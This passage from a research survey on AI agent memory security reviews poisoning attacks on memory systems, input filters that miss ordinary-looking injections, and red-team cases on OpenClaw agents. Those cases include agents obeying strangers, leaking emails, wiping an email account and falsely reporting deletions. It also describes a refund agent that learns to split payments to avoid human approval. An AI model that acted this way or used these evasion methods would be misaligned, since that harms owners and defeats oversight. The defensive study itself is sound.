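- Insertion: after the session, the memory contains the attacker's text, a paraphrase or a fragment of it.
- Retrieval: the memory supplies some of this content to a later session.
- Persistence: the supplied content comes from an entry that the original write created or changed.
- Propagation: the supplied content comes from an entry that picked it up later. For instance, the agent may make the transfer and then save a record of having made it.
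- Reach: the agent does what the attacker wanted in a later session. Yang and colleagues report this as a share of later tasks and as a share of whole series.

Three of the memory systems show how much the design matters. A-MEM saves each session as a note, links related notes and returns notes that can retain much of the original text. Graphiti also keeps the text of each session, but it uses the text to build a graph of people, things and their relations, and returns only short facts from this graph. Letta has searchable archives and a small core memory, which it gives the model in every session.

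The table gives results for series within one type of work, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In the adapted attacks, another model rewrote the attacker's text to suit each memory system.

| System and attack | Inserted | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Acted on, if retrieved | Reach, share of later tasks | Reach, share of series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM, basic | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
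| Graphiti, basic | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta, basic | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| A-MEM, adapted | 98% | 93% | 47% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti, adapted | 100% | 31% | 30% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta, adapted | 96% | 72% | 64% | 46% | 51% |

With the basic attack, all three systems nearly always stored the text, and the agent acted on about a quarter of what it retrieved. The attack's reach across later tasks therefore differed between systems almost entirely because of retrieval. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti's store held the attacker's text word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it. An auditor who searched only the store would find the attack and might wrongly conclude that it had influenced the agent.

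Adapting the attack roughly doubled its reach across later tasks in A-MEM and tripled it in Letta, mainly because the agent followed the retrieved text more often. Graphiti's results barely changed. A developer who tested only the basic attack would have judged Letta clearly safer than A-MEM, but the adapted attack reached slightly more tasks in Letta.

Propagation makes a poisoned memory harder to clean up. With the adapted attacks, 63% of the retrievals that contained hostile content in A-MEM included at least one later copy, compared with 54% in Letta and 37% in Graphiti. In 13% of these retrievals in A-MEM and 18% in Graphiti, the hostile content came only from later copies. Deleting the original entry would not have removed these copies, so an owner would also need a record of which entries came from which sessions.

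The effect of a poisoned entry also depends on the model. Yang and colleagues tested three other models with the attack texts they had adapted using Luna. Graphiti had the lowest reach with every model, from 0.3% to 9% of later tasks. Letta's reach varied more, from 5% with GPT-5.4-mini to 46% with Luna. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved hostile content in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15%. These figures are not a fair ranking of the models, because the attacks were designed for Luna.

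The form of an entry may also affect how much weight the model gives it. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked five memory systems through emails and calendar invitations. The agent was least likely to act on false entries in ExpeL, which stores past tasks as examples. Torres and colleagues think this is because the model treats an example as less authoritative than a fact. But with ExpeL the agent followed a standard prompt injection 92% of the time, while with most of the other systems it almost never did.

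### Why earlier sessions protected Letta

Yang and colleagues also mixed the four types of work within one series. Letta then had the highest reach of all five systems, at 14.3% of later tasks. In a further test, they filled the memory with an average of 48 harmless conversations before the attack, and Letta's reach fell to zero:

| System | Retrieved, no earlier history | Reach, no earlier history | Retrieved, after about 48 conversations | Reach, after about 48 conversations |
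|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% | 8.2% | 38% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 13% | 2.7% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 56% | 14.3% | 8% | 0% |

Letta still stored the attacker's text in 96% of the runs with a long history. Yang and colleagues think Letta's core memory explains the difference. When the store is empty, the attacker's text is among the first things Letta processes and can enter the core, where the model sees it in every later session. This fits their finding that, without earlier history, Letta's reach stayed at about 15% even more than 30 sessions after the attack, while the reach of the other systems fell.

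After 48 conversations, the core already holds other material, which may affect what Letta adds to it and how Letta summarises new information. The attacker's text then mostly stays in the archives, where searches rarely find it. Searches did return some of it in about 200 later tasks, but the agent never acted on it. This suggests that the text's influence came mainly from its place in the core and was much weaker through ordinary retrieval. Yang and colleagues also inserted the attack halfway through a series, when the memory already held some entries. In series within one type of work, this cut the attack's reach from 46% to 7% in Letta, but only from 44% to 32% in A-MEM.

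The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly, which they could have done by blocking writes to the core. The process that adapted the attacks also started each trial with an empty memory, so an attack adapted to a full memory might do better. If the explanation is right, an agent with this design is most vulnerable in its first few sessions.

A long history doesn't always protect an agent from a false entry. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Mem0 and MemGPT, Letta's predecessor. Even with 500 other records in memory, between 38.6% and 44.4% of the answers matched what the attacker wanted. The test used requests designed to retrieve the false entry, whereas Yang and colleagues used ordinary tasks that might have nothing to do with it. Other records can make an agent retrieve a false entry less often, but the entry may still do harm when a user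 asks about its subject.

### Why input filters miss ordinary-looking facts

A developer might try to keep poisoned entries out of memory by scanning incoming text for prompt injections. Dash and colleagues tested four existing filters on their attacks. They distinguished attacks with recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something, from those that read like ordinary information.

| Filter | All attacks caught | Attacks with recognisable signs | Ordinary-looking attacks | Harmless texts flagged |
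|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 84% | 43% | 1% |

For an assistant that reads 60 harmless emails a day, PromptArmor would raise a false alarm about every other day, and CommandSans would raise 27 a day. Even PromptArmor, the best of the four, missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks.

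Training the filters on memory attacks helped only a little. PIGuard's detection of ordinary-looking attacks rose from 18% to 47%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%, or about three false alarms a day for the same assistant. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to detect injections, became slightly worse overall after the researchers adapted it.

Torres and colleagues found an even larger effect of wording. PromptArmor, run with GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of their attacks when they were written as firm instructions, but only 6% when they were written as false facts or polite requests. DataFilter caught none of either version. PromptArmor seems to have responded to an authoritative tone, which an attacker doesn't need. Karunanidhi's filter had the same weakness.

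A check just before storage can use more information, including who sent the text and what the entry would lead the agent to do. In the strictest defence that Torres and colleagues tested, a model rates each proposed entry on seven points, such as its source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. Code then applies fixed thresholds to the ratings, and a second model call looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first call.

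Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the false entries. With the strict check, they stored an average of 15% with three of the four models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. Adding a second check at retrieval reduced the success rate of the whole attack to below 12% with the three stronger models and to 20% with Llama. In A-MEM, the defences lowered the similarity between the agent's answers and the correct ones by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Torres and colleagues report similarly small losses for the other memory systems. The result is promising, but the attacks were not designed to get past the defence.

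### Entries that are harmful only in combination

Some attacks are hard to catch with a check before storage because each entry looks harmless on its own. Suppose an attacker sends the online shop three emails, and the agent stores a note from each. The first mentions a second address for returned goods, the second says that returns sent there arrive faster, and the third gives the address. When a customer asks where to return a kettle, the agent may retrieve all three notes and give her the attacker's address.

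Gao and colleagues tested such combinations in July 2026, in a benchmark of 1,227 cases that people had checked by hand. They compared them with single harmful entries and with entries that do nothing until a particular situation arises, such as the preparation of a monthly report. The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's goal, averaged over ten models:

| Defence | One harmful entry | Several entries that combine | Entry that waits for a trigger |
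|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check before writing | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model judges each write | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Consistency check, novelty filter and source ranking together | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check compares a new entry with trusted memories and rejects it if it seems to contradict or replace them. This works well when one entry contains the whole attack. When an attack is split across several entries, each one may contradict nothing, and the check can't account for later entries or the request that will bring them together. An entry with a trigger can also pass, because nothing in the current situation shows what it will do.

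Ranking by source had almost the opposite pattern. It did little against single entries but cut the success rate of combinations from 52% to 17%, probably because the agent retrieved only three memories per request and a combination fails if any of its parts is not retrieved. Using several defences together worked best, but about one in eight combinations and one in seven triggered entries still succeeded.

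When the researchers deleted the hostile entries and ran the search again, more than 90% of the corrupted answers became correct for all three types of attack. But the researchers already knew which entries to delete. In practice, someone would first have to recognise that three harmless notes belong together, and the agent might already have saved copies.

### What protection costs

An agent that refuses every write to memory is safe from poisoning but can't learn anything. Gao and colleagues tested such agents on tasks that needed a legitimate memory update, and the agents got only 2.2% right.

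The side effects of their other defences are harder to judge. With each defence in the table, the agents still answered 93% to 94% of harmless requests correctly, compared with 94.4% without one. But these requests relied on background information that the consistency check, for instance, accepted automatically, so the figures are little help in estimating how many useful new memories an agent would lose. Where a defence had an adjustable threshold, Gao and colleagues aimed to keep 85% of harmless memories, so an agent might lose about one in seven.

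MPBench measured only attacks, so it could not test Dash and colleagues' argument that a more useful memory is also easier to poison. Yang and colleagues measured both. After the long series with earlier conversations, they asked a question about those conversations:

| System | Questions answered correctly | Reach, share of later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 77% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 75% | 5.3% |
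| Graphiti | 70% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 65% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 64% | 2.6% |

The two systems with the best recall were also the easiest to poison, which supports the argument. But Graphiti was both more accurate and safer than Mem0, so some designs are worse on both counts. Five systems are too few to establish a general relationship.

Some exposure to poisoned entries seems to bring no benefit. Gao and colleagues found that once an agent retrieved at least one memory per request, retrieving additional memories hardly improved its answers to harmless requests but made poisoning more successful, especially with combinations. They also compared two search methods in Mem0 with 500 other records in memory. Searching by meaning and keywords together led to corrupted answers in about 40% of cases, compared with about 21% for searching by meaning alone, which also gave more correct answers to harmless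 requests.

The results for Hermes and Letta suggest that designers should be strictest about the memory that loads in every session. A designer could let an agent save freely to a searchable archive but require the owner's approval before anything enters the memory that always loads. None of these studies tested this design, but it would need far fewer approvals than checking every write. The archive would still be open to false entries, so the designer would also have to separate what an agent may store from what an entry may authorise. The shop's agent could then find the note about photos when the customer writes again, but a rule in code would still require a photo before the refund.

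## Red teaming of deployed agents: OpenClaw and Microsoft's reports

A rule requiring a photo before each refund protects the shop only if the agent cannot change the rule. In early 2026, agents running on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant whose memory Dash and colleagues tested, could edit the files that held their own instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six such agents.

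### The parts of OpenClaw

OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer or on a rented server. A program called the gateway connects a language model of the owner's choice to chat apps, tools and a scheduler. Plain text files in one folder hold what the agent knows about itself and its owner. In version 2026.2.9, from February 2026, the parts worked like this:

| Part | What it contains | When it reaches the model |
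|---|---|---|
| Instruction and identity files | AGENTS.md sets operating rules, SOUL.md sets the persona and its limits, and smaller files describe the owner, the agent and its tools | Every turn |
| Long-term memory | MEMORY.md holds lasting facts, preferences and decisions | Every turn in private sessions, never in group chats |
| Daily logs | One dated file of running notes per day | When the agent reads them, as its instructions tell it to do at the start of a session |
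| Heartbeat | A checklist for background work, which the gateway tells the agent to go through every 30 minutes | Every turn |
| Tools | Shell commands, files, a web browser, messaging, and a search over the memory files | When the model calls one and receives the result |

These parts closely match CoALA's. The instruction files are procedural memory, MEMORY.md is semantic memory and the daily logs are episodic memory. While Sumers and colleagues advise designers to set write permissions separately for each memory, an OpenClaw agent could change all of these files, including its own operating instructions. An owner can ask for shorter replies in a chat and have the agent add the preference to its instructions, but anyone else who persuades the agent can also change how it behaves in every later session. A rule in AGENTS.md is not a control point, because the model may ignore or delete it.

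### Six agents on a live server

Shapira and colleagues ran each agent on its own virtual machine and connected it to an email account and to Discord, a group chat service. The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights. Each had an owner who set it up and controlled its permissions, but other people could also send it messages.

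The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong, one of which happened after the two weeks, and five in which an attack did not work as planned. The agents rarely acted without a message from a person, and their heartbeats and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The study therefore mainly shows how the agents dealt with people.

### Obeying people who were not the owner

A researcher with no authority over Doug and Mira asked them to run shell commands, list and move files, and pass on data. They did most of what she asked, even when the request had no stated purpose and did not benefit their owner. When another researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with the owner, Doug treated the request as suspicious and refused, but revealed the owner's private email address in the exchange.

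Ash disclosed more information to a researcher who was not its owner. He described an urgent problem with lost emails and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash returned 124 records listing senders and subjects, though most of the records had nothing to do with him. When he asked, it also sent the full text of nine emails between other people.

Jarvis managed a mailbox where the researchers had planted fake personal data. It refused a direct request for the owner's social security number. When the same person asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the social security number, bank account number and medical details unredacted. The refusal depended on what the request mentioned, not on who was asking or what the reply contained.

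In the refund example, the order database releases only orders belonging to the customer who is writing, whatever the agent requests. A similar rule in the email tool, letting only the owner retrieve the owner's mail, would have stopped both leaks without requiring the model to recognise sensitive data.

### An agent that disabled its own email

A researcher who did not own Ash asked it to keep a secret, a made-up password she had sent by email. Ash agreed, but revealed in a public channel that a secret existed. She then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, but she kept pressing, so it looked for alternatives. It suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the nuclear option. She approved, then approved again when Ash asked a second time, and Ash reset the account.

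The reset removed only the email software's settings on Ash's machine, so the message with the password was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Ash could no longer use its email, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand. It would have been much simpler for the researcher to change her password.

Shapira and colleagues compare this to the frame problem in early AI, the difficulty of working out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Ash did not take into account that its owner needed the email too. But the scaffold also let Ash take a drastic step at an outsider's request. Ash asked for confirmation twice, but both times it asked the outsider, who wanted the email deleted.

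### Reports that did not match the system

After the reset, Ash reported that it had deleted the secret. Anyone who relied on this report would have believed the password was safe, but the owner could still see the email in the mailbox.

A second false report came from a privacy dispute. Ash had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each of Ash's proposed remedies as inadequate. Ash removed the names from its memory file and daily logs and said the record was gone. But the current session still contained the whole conversation, and another researcher soon caught Ash acknowledging that it knew the man who had complained. Ash also said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it replied each time somebody wrote to it. The scaffold gave it no way to mute a conversation.

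In another test, a researcher asked Ash to record the time of each check in a file and to watch the file for changes. Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. The report was true but left out what mattered to the owner, that a short task had become a permanent load on the server.

The language model writes such reports like any other text, and nothing in the scaffold checks them against the state of the system. A tool that searches the mailbox after a deletion and returns what it finds would give a more reliable report. The dispute also shows that OpenClaw's daily logs are a weak audit point. The documentation describes them as append-only, but Ash removed entries when an outsider demanded it.

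### Two cases in which agents held their boundaries

After getting the emails from Jarvis, the same researcher claimed that a bank account number in one of them was wrong and asked Jarvis to correct it. The email server stored its data on the same disk, so Jarvis could have changed the files directly. Jarvis kept refusing to do so, even when he argued that the designers must have intended this kind of access. It would use only the email program's normal interface, which could not edit received messages.

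In the other case, a researcher tried to make an agent spread hostile instructions to other agents. He disguised them in encoded text and in an image, then tried fake configuration settings and fake administrator tags. The agent decoded the text, recognised the instructions in the image, and treated the tags as ordinary words. It refused every attempt, including more than 14 variations of the last approach.

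These refusals are encouraging, but the attacks were easy to recognize. Ash was less careful with instructions that were presented as cooperation. A researcher persuaded it to help write a constitution for the Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory. He could still edit the document, and later added rules to it. Ash followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. It also shared the link with Jarvis without being asked. The document was harmless when Ash saved the link, so a check at that point would not have caught the problem. The scaffold would have had to save a fixed copy or check the document again each time it changed.

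### Model, scaffold and configuration

Most of the failures had causes in more than one place:

| Failure | Model | Scaffold | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying outsiders | Complies if the request looks harmless | Does not check who sent a request before a tool runs | Outsiders could write to agents that had unrestricted shell access |
| Disabling the email | Picks a drastic remedy for a small problem | Does not require the owner's approval for destructive actions | No tool for deleting a single email |
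| False reports | Describes a task as done without checking | Does not compare reports with the system's state | Ash's email software and the provider's mailbox were separate |
| Endless background scripts | Does not set an end condition | Does not limit how long a script runs | Agents could start any process |
| Accepting a false owner | Trusts a displayed name | Does not carry earlier suspicions into a new conversation | The owner's fixed user ID was not in the instructions |

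In the case behind the last row, a researcher posed as Ash's owner. In a channel where Ash had already dealt with him, it compared user IDs and refused. In a new private conversation, it accepted him as the owner, deleted its own memory and identity files at his request, and let him reassign administrator access. Adding the owner's user ID to the instructions would help, but Ash could edit those too. A gateway check of the ID before any tool runs would be stronger protection.

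One failure was outside the control of Quinn's owner. Quinn's answers about the jailing of a Hong Kong newspaper owner and about research on censorship in language models broke off with an unknown error from Moonshot's service.

Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering could fix from those that may need a different kind of agent. They put prompt injection in the second group, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens. This is a good reason not to rely on the model to recognise a stranger's orders, but code outside the model can still limit what the agent can do when it follows them.

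### Failures found, not counted

The study shows that these failures can happen, since one clear example is enough to establish that. Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate how often the failures happen, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers failed to pass as Ash's owner before one succeeded.

The successes are also hard to turn into rates. Even if the 14 refused variations had been independent trials, they would be compatible with an attack that works up to 19% of the time. The results don't support a comparison of the two models either. Every case in which an outsider took control of an agent involved Ash, which used Kimi K2.5, but Ash appears in seven of the eleven failures, and Doug and Mira were on a different chat server with different people.

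### Heartbeats that share memory with the user

*Agents of Chaos* could report little about background work because the heartbeats were broken. In March, *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such work on the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. In that version, a heartbeat ran in the same session as the owner's conversation, so whatever the agent read in the background entered the context from which it later answered its owner. The owner normally saw nothing of the heartbeat unless the agent raised an alert.

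Zhang and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted false posts in it. Three posts recommended software versions with known security holes, three promoted the riskier of two invented financial services, and three cited academic papers that do not exist. The posts gave the agents no instructions. Five agents with different personalities, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during heartbeats, and their owner then asked them a related question. The researchers used another call to Haiku to judge whether the false post had misled the agent.

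When the question came in the same session and both the author's status and the comments supported the post, the post misled the agents 47% of the time on average. The rate was 61% for the personality described as bold and 17% for the sceptical one. Comments that agreed with the post had more effect than whether a moderator had written it, which is a concern because an attacker can create several accounts more easily than become a moderator. Access to web search lowered the average only to 44%, partly because the agents did not always use it.

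To see whether the false claims lasted, Zhang and colleagues had the owner ask the agent to save its notes, then started a new session. They tested this with the false post alone and with the post among 19 harmless ones. The table gives results without web search:

| How the owner asks the agent to save | Post alone: saved | Post alone: misled later | One post in 20: saved | One post in 20: misled later |
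|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not ask | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Instruction to review the session and update MEMORY.md | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

In the first row, which serves as a control, agents that had saved nothing never gave the wrong answer in a new session, so the errors in the other rows very probably came from the saved notes. Error rates were much lower in the more realistic condition, where one post in 20 was false. With five agents and nine false posts, each figure is based on about 45 runs. The 18% in the last row represents eight runs, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 31%. Web search reduced the observed rate to 11%.

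An owner who asks an agent to save what it has learned probably means what the two of them discussed, but the agent doesn't separate that from its background reading, because both are in one session. The zeros in the first row may also be too low for an agent in long use, since OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before it compresses a full context. Zhang and colleagues suggest separate sessions for heartbeats, a recorded source for each memory, and stronger checks before such memories affect sensitive tasks, but they did not test these remedies.

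### What has changed in OpenClaw since

OpenClaw has changed a great deal since these experiments. Version 2.0, from 30 August 2026, contained about half of all the code changes its developers had ever merged (Rudolph, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*). The rates for the January version and the cases from February may therefore not apply to the current version.

The shared session is still the default, though. On 14 March 2026, a developer, George Zhang, added an option to run each heartbeat in a fresh session (*Heartbeat*, 2026). The stated reason was cost, since the option cut a heartbeat from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. In October, OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat* still listed the option as off by default. By then, the standard heartbeat prompt was narrower and told the agent not to repeat old tasks from earlier chats, and owners had to set up regular inbox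 checks themselves. But a heartbeat could still end silently and leave its result in the context for the owner's next message.

By late November, OpenClaw had replaced heartbeats with ordinary scheduled jobs, each with its own prompt, settings and run history. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation gets one such job, called Proactive check, which runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation unless the owner changes it. The run history gives investigators a better record to audit than before, and owners can choose to run the job in isolation, but by default background work and conversation still share one context.

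OpenClaw has also had an outside security audit. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of OpenClaw's own account, reports that the firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none of them critical, and that OpenClaw fixed all those that needed action. Some arose because permissions were lost between the steps of a request, others because the agent performed a different action from the one that had been checked. Developers can fix faults in code like these more reliably than they can fix a model's judgement. Version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

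### Microsoft's year of red teaming

A study of six agents in one laboratory might have found problems peculiar to its setup. Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose poisoned email assistant appeared in its first taxonomy, has attacked a wider range of deployed agents. In June 2026 it revised the taxonomy after twelve months of this work. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven ways in which agents fail:

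- Supply-chain compromise: a plugin, prompt template or tool description from a third party contains instructions that change what the agent does.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal.
- Escalation of trust between agents: one agent claims an identity or a permission, and the agent that coordinates the work does not verify it.
- Visual attacks: an agent that operates a screen follows instructions in an image or a piece of text that a person would not notice.
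- Session contamination: something the agent reads early in a session biases its later steps, although no single step looks wrong.
- Abuse of plugin protocols: a hostile server exploits the trust built into standards for connecting models to tools, for instance by overriding the instructions of another server.
- Disclosure of capabilities: the agent reveals its tools, its memory interface or the rules that decide when it asks for approval.

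Several of these resemble events in *Agents of Chaos*. Ash's constitution worked much like a compromised component, because an outsider controlled text the agent had accepted as its rules. The heartbeat experiment is a case of session contamination.

Some failures recurred in Microsoft's engagements. Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way in, and the red team often combined it with memory poisoning so that a single success affected later sessions. Session contamination was also very effective, and it was hard to detect because a defender would have to analyse the whole session, which most systems could not do. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on system details that the agent had revealed, often simply because someone asked.

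Microsoft describes these failures as frequent but does not state how many it found, how many systems it attacked, how many attempts failed or which products were involved. Red teams also choose targets and methods they expect to expose failures. The report is good evidence that the failures extend beyond one open-source assistant, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely its own agent is to fail in these ways.

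For contaminated sessions, it recommends tracking where each piece of context came from, keeping trusted instructions separate from retrieved text, and limiting how much outside content a session can take in. Running heartbeats in isolation would be one way to apply that limit. Against supply-chain attacks, it recommends pinning the version of every external tool and treating tool descriptions as code. When several agents work together, it recommends that each prove its identity cryptographically instead of just stating its role.

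### Making human approval harder to get around

Microsoft's red team most consistently exploited failures in human approval, in which agents carried out high-impact actions that no one had meaningfully agreed to. Approval is often the last control point before an action, so Microsoft proposes several changes to how it works.

Code should decide when the agent must ask for approval, and should require it every time an action meets a stated condition. If the model decides, it will sometimes not ask. For example, if it has a 95% chance of asking before each risky action, the chance that at least one of 20 such actions goes ahead without approval is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A rule in the scaffold that holds every refund above £30 for approval doesn't have this problem, provided that all refunds pass through it.

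The approval screen should describe the actual tool call, not repeat the agent's account of it. An agent that has followed instructions in a hostile email might describe its next step as "resolve the customer's complaint". A summary generated by code from the call itself would read "pay £600 to a new account", which an employee is much more likely to question. If an action has several parts, the screen should list each one, so that approving a harmless part doesn't also approve the rest.

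Checks on an agent's actions should be stricter when the actions are harder to undo or could do more damage. For example, an agent might save a draft without asking, need one person's approval to send an email, and need two people's approval to make a large payment. This reduces the number of requests, so people are less likely to approve them without reading them. Microsoft also recommends monitoring how often an agent asks for approval, since an unusual number of requests may be a sign of an attack.

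Microsoft reports no test of how much these changes help, and the changes leave open who should approve an action. Ash asked for approval twice and got it from the wrong person, so the scaffold must send the request to a verified owner. Sorting actions by how easily someone could undo them is also difficult for an agent like Ash, because listing a folder and wiping an email account are both shell commands. The scaffold would have to work out what each command does before choosing the level of approval. Separate tools for separate actions make this much easier. With a tool that could only delete one email, Ash could have asked its owner to approve that deletion and would have had no reason to consider a reset.

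## Agents that write their own procedures

If Ash had been able to save its solutions as procedures, it might have stored the email reset as its method for removing secrets and used it again the next time somebody asked.

Procedural memory differs from the other long-term stores because the agent later carries out what is stored there. The difference is less sharp in language-model agents than in Soar, because they can also obey instructions stored among their facts, as the red team's email assistant did. But many agents save skills as program code, which, once called, runs without the model reconsidering each step. *Always-On Agents* therefore sets stricter requirements for authorising, limiting and reversing a skill than a fact. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, adds that turning an experience into a procedure can carry outdated assumptions and copied permissions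 into every later run.

### Soar's chunks and Voyager's skills

When Soar resolves an impasse, chunking turns the reasoning into a rule, called a chunk. Laird writes that the current version produces rules that are correct relative to that reasoning, so if the reasoning relied on a false fact, the rule preserves the error. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a page of the Soar manual, describes another source of wrong rules. Suppose a kitchen robot reaches safe results only because its preferences steer it away from hot pans. A chunk that omits those preferences from its conditions can produce the same result where it isn't safe. Soar can trace the relevant preferences and add them to the chunk.

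Chunks take effect without being tested first, but Soar has some safeguards. Chunking is off by default, and Soar doesn't use it for decisions based on learned numerical values, because those decisions might turn out differently next time. A developer can use Soar to trace how a chunk was formed. Soar can also forget learned rules that it rarely uses, although this would not remove a bad rule that it uses often.

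*Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) describes an early language-model agent with a skill library. The agent, also called Voyager, plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a program for it. Voyager runs the program and returns any errors and game messages to GPT-4, which can revise the code, for up to four rounds in total. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded. If it did, Voyager saves the program as a skill, with a short description. For each new task, Voyager retrieves the five skills whose descriptions fit best, and new skills can call older ones.

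Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. It found 73% fewer without the second GPT-4, which checked whether each task had succeeded but not how Voyager had done it. Leaving the method unchecked does no harm in Minecraft, but Wang and colleagues write that people would have to add safety constraints before using the design in a physical robot.

A chunk's conditions come from the reasoning that produced it, whereas Voyager finds a skill only by searching descriptions. It may therefore retrieve a skill in a situation that resembles the original but lacks whatever made the skill appropriate there. The library can also spread hostile skills. In *EvoSkill Injection* (2026), such skills raised the share of harmful responses from 6.5% to 19.2% in AutoSkill and from 8.8% to 15.2% in ExpeL, while Voyager's share reached 32.5%. ExpeL also became less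 useful, as its explicit refusals rose from 16.2% to 51.0%.

Voyager can add skills for acting in Minecraft but can't change how it learns or makes decisions. Sumers and colleagues warn that changing those procedures puts both an agent's functioning and its alignment at risk. In 2023 they knew of no language agent that made such changes, but OpenClaw's agents can now edit their own operating instructions.

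### Less safe after ordinary practice

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves, an effect the paper calls misevolution. Each experiment let one of four parts change: the model's weights, the memory, the tools or the workflow (the order in which an agent calls its models). Sumers and colleagues would count the weights, tools and workflow as procedural memory. The memory experiments used saved strategies and past cases, which also guided later actions.

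In one experiment, a coding agent called SE-Agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and summarised what it had learned as strategies. In another, a system called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a workflow that solved more programming exercises. Shao and colleagues then gave both agents 160 requests for malicious code. They also tried adding a sentence to the prompt that told the agent to treat memories only as references, or to consider safety when combining answers:

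| Part that changed | Result | Before | After | After, with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow generates three answers and picks one. It tends to pick the most detailed, which for a malicious request is often the most harmful. A person who reviewed only the workflow's layout would probably have approved it.

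Models that trained themselves on coding tasks they had generated became gradually less safe, even when those tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. When agents built a tool for a harmless task and reused it in a riskier one, between 56% and 76% of the runs were unsafe, depending on the model.

Nobody attacked these agents while their weights, strategies or workflow changed, but the table measures their responses to malicious requests. It therefore shows that practice weakened a safeguard, not that the agents began writing malicious code unprompted. Another experiment comes closer to showing harm in ordinary use. Shao and colleagues had a simulated customer-service agent save its past cases with the customers' ratings, and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had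 granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn ratings.

### When success counts as approval

The refund agent learned from a signal that did not separate good decisions from generous ones. The same problem arises if an agent counts each error-free run of a procedure as confirmation that the procedure is right. Suppose the online shop's agent is allowed to revise its refund procedure, and treats a revision as confirmed when the payment goes through and the customer closes the complaint. It starts with a sound procedure, which is to check the order, ask for a photo, and refund the card.

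1. A customer can't upload her photo, and an employee tells the agent to pay anyway. The agent adds a step: if the upload fails, refund without a photo. It leaves out that an employee gave permission.
2. More customers report failed uploads. Their refunds all go through, and their complaints close faster than those with photos. The agent drops the request for a photo.
3. Refunds above £30 wait for an employee, which annoys customers. The agent pays one £45 refund as two payments of £22.50, and neither needs approval. It saves this as its method for larger refunds.

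By the third revision, the agent has learned to avoid human approval, although nobody attacked it and no step produced an error. Each further use also makes the procedure look more reliable. Even if every improper refund had a 2% chance of registering as a failure, the procedure would have a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of running 30 times without one. A measure that can detect the harm, such as a count of refunds without photos, would be a better signal. To prevent the third revision, the payment service could apply the £30 threshold to the total for each order.

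An attacker can use the same loop. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes attacks that supply repeated, genuine successes, so that the agent learns a skill but not the conditions that made it appropriate.

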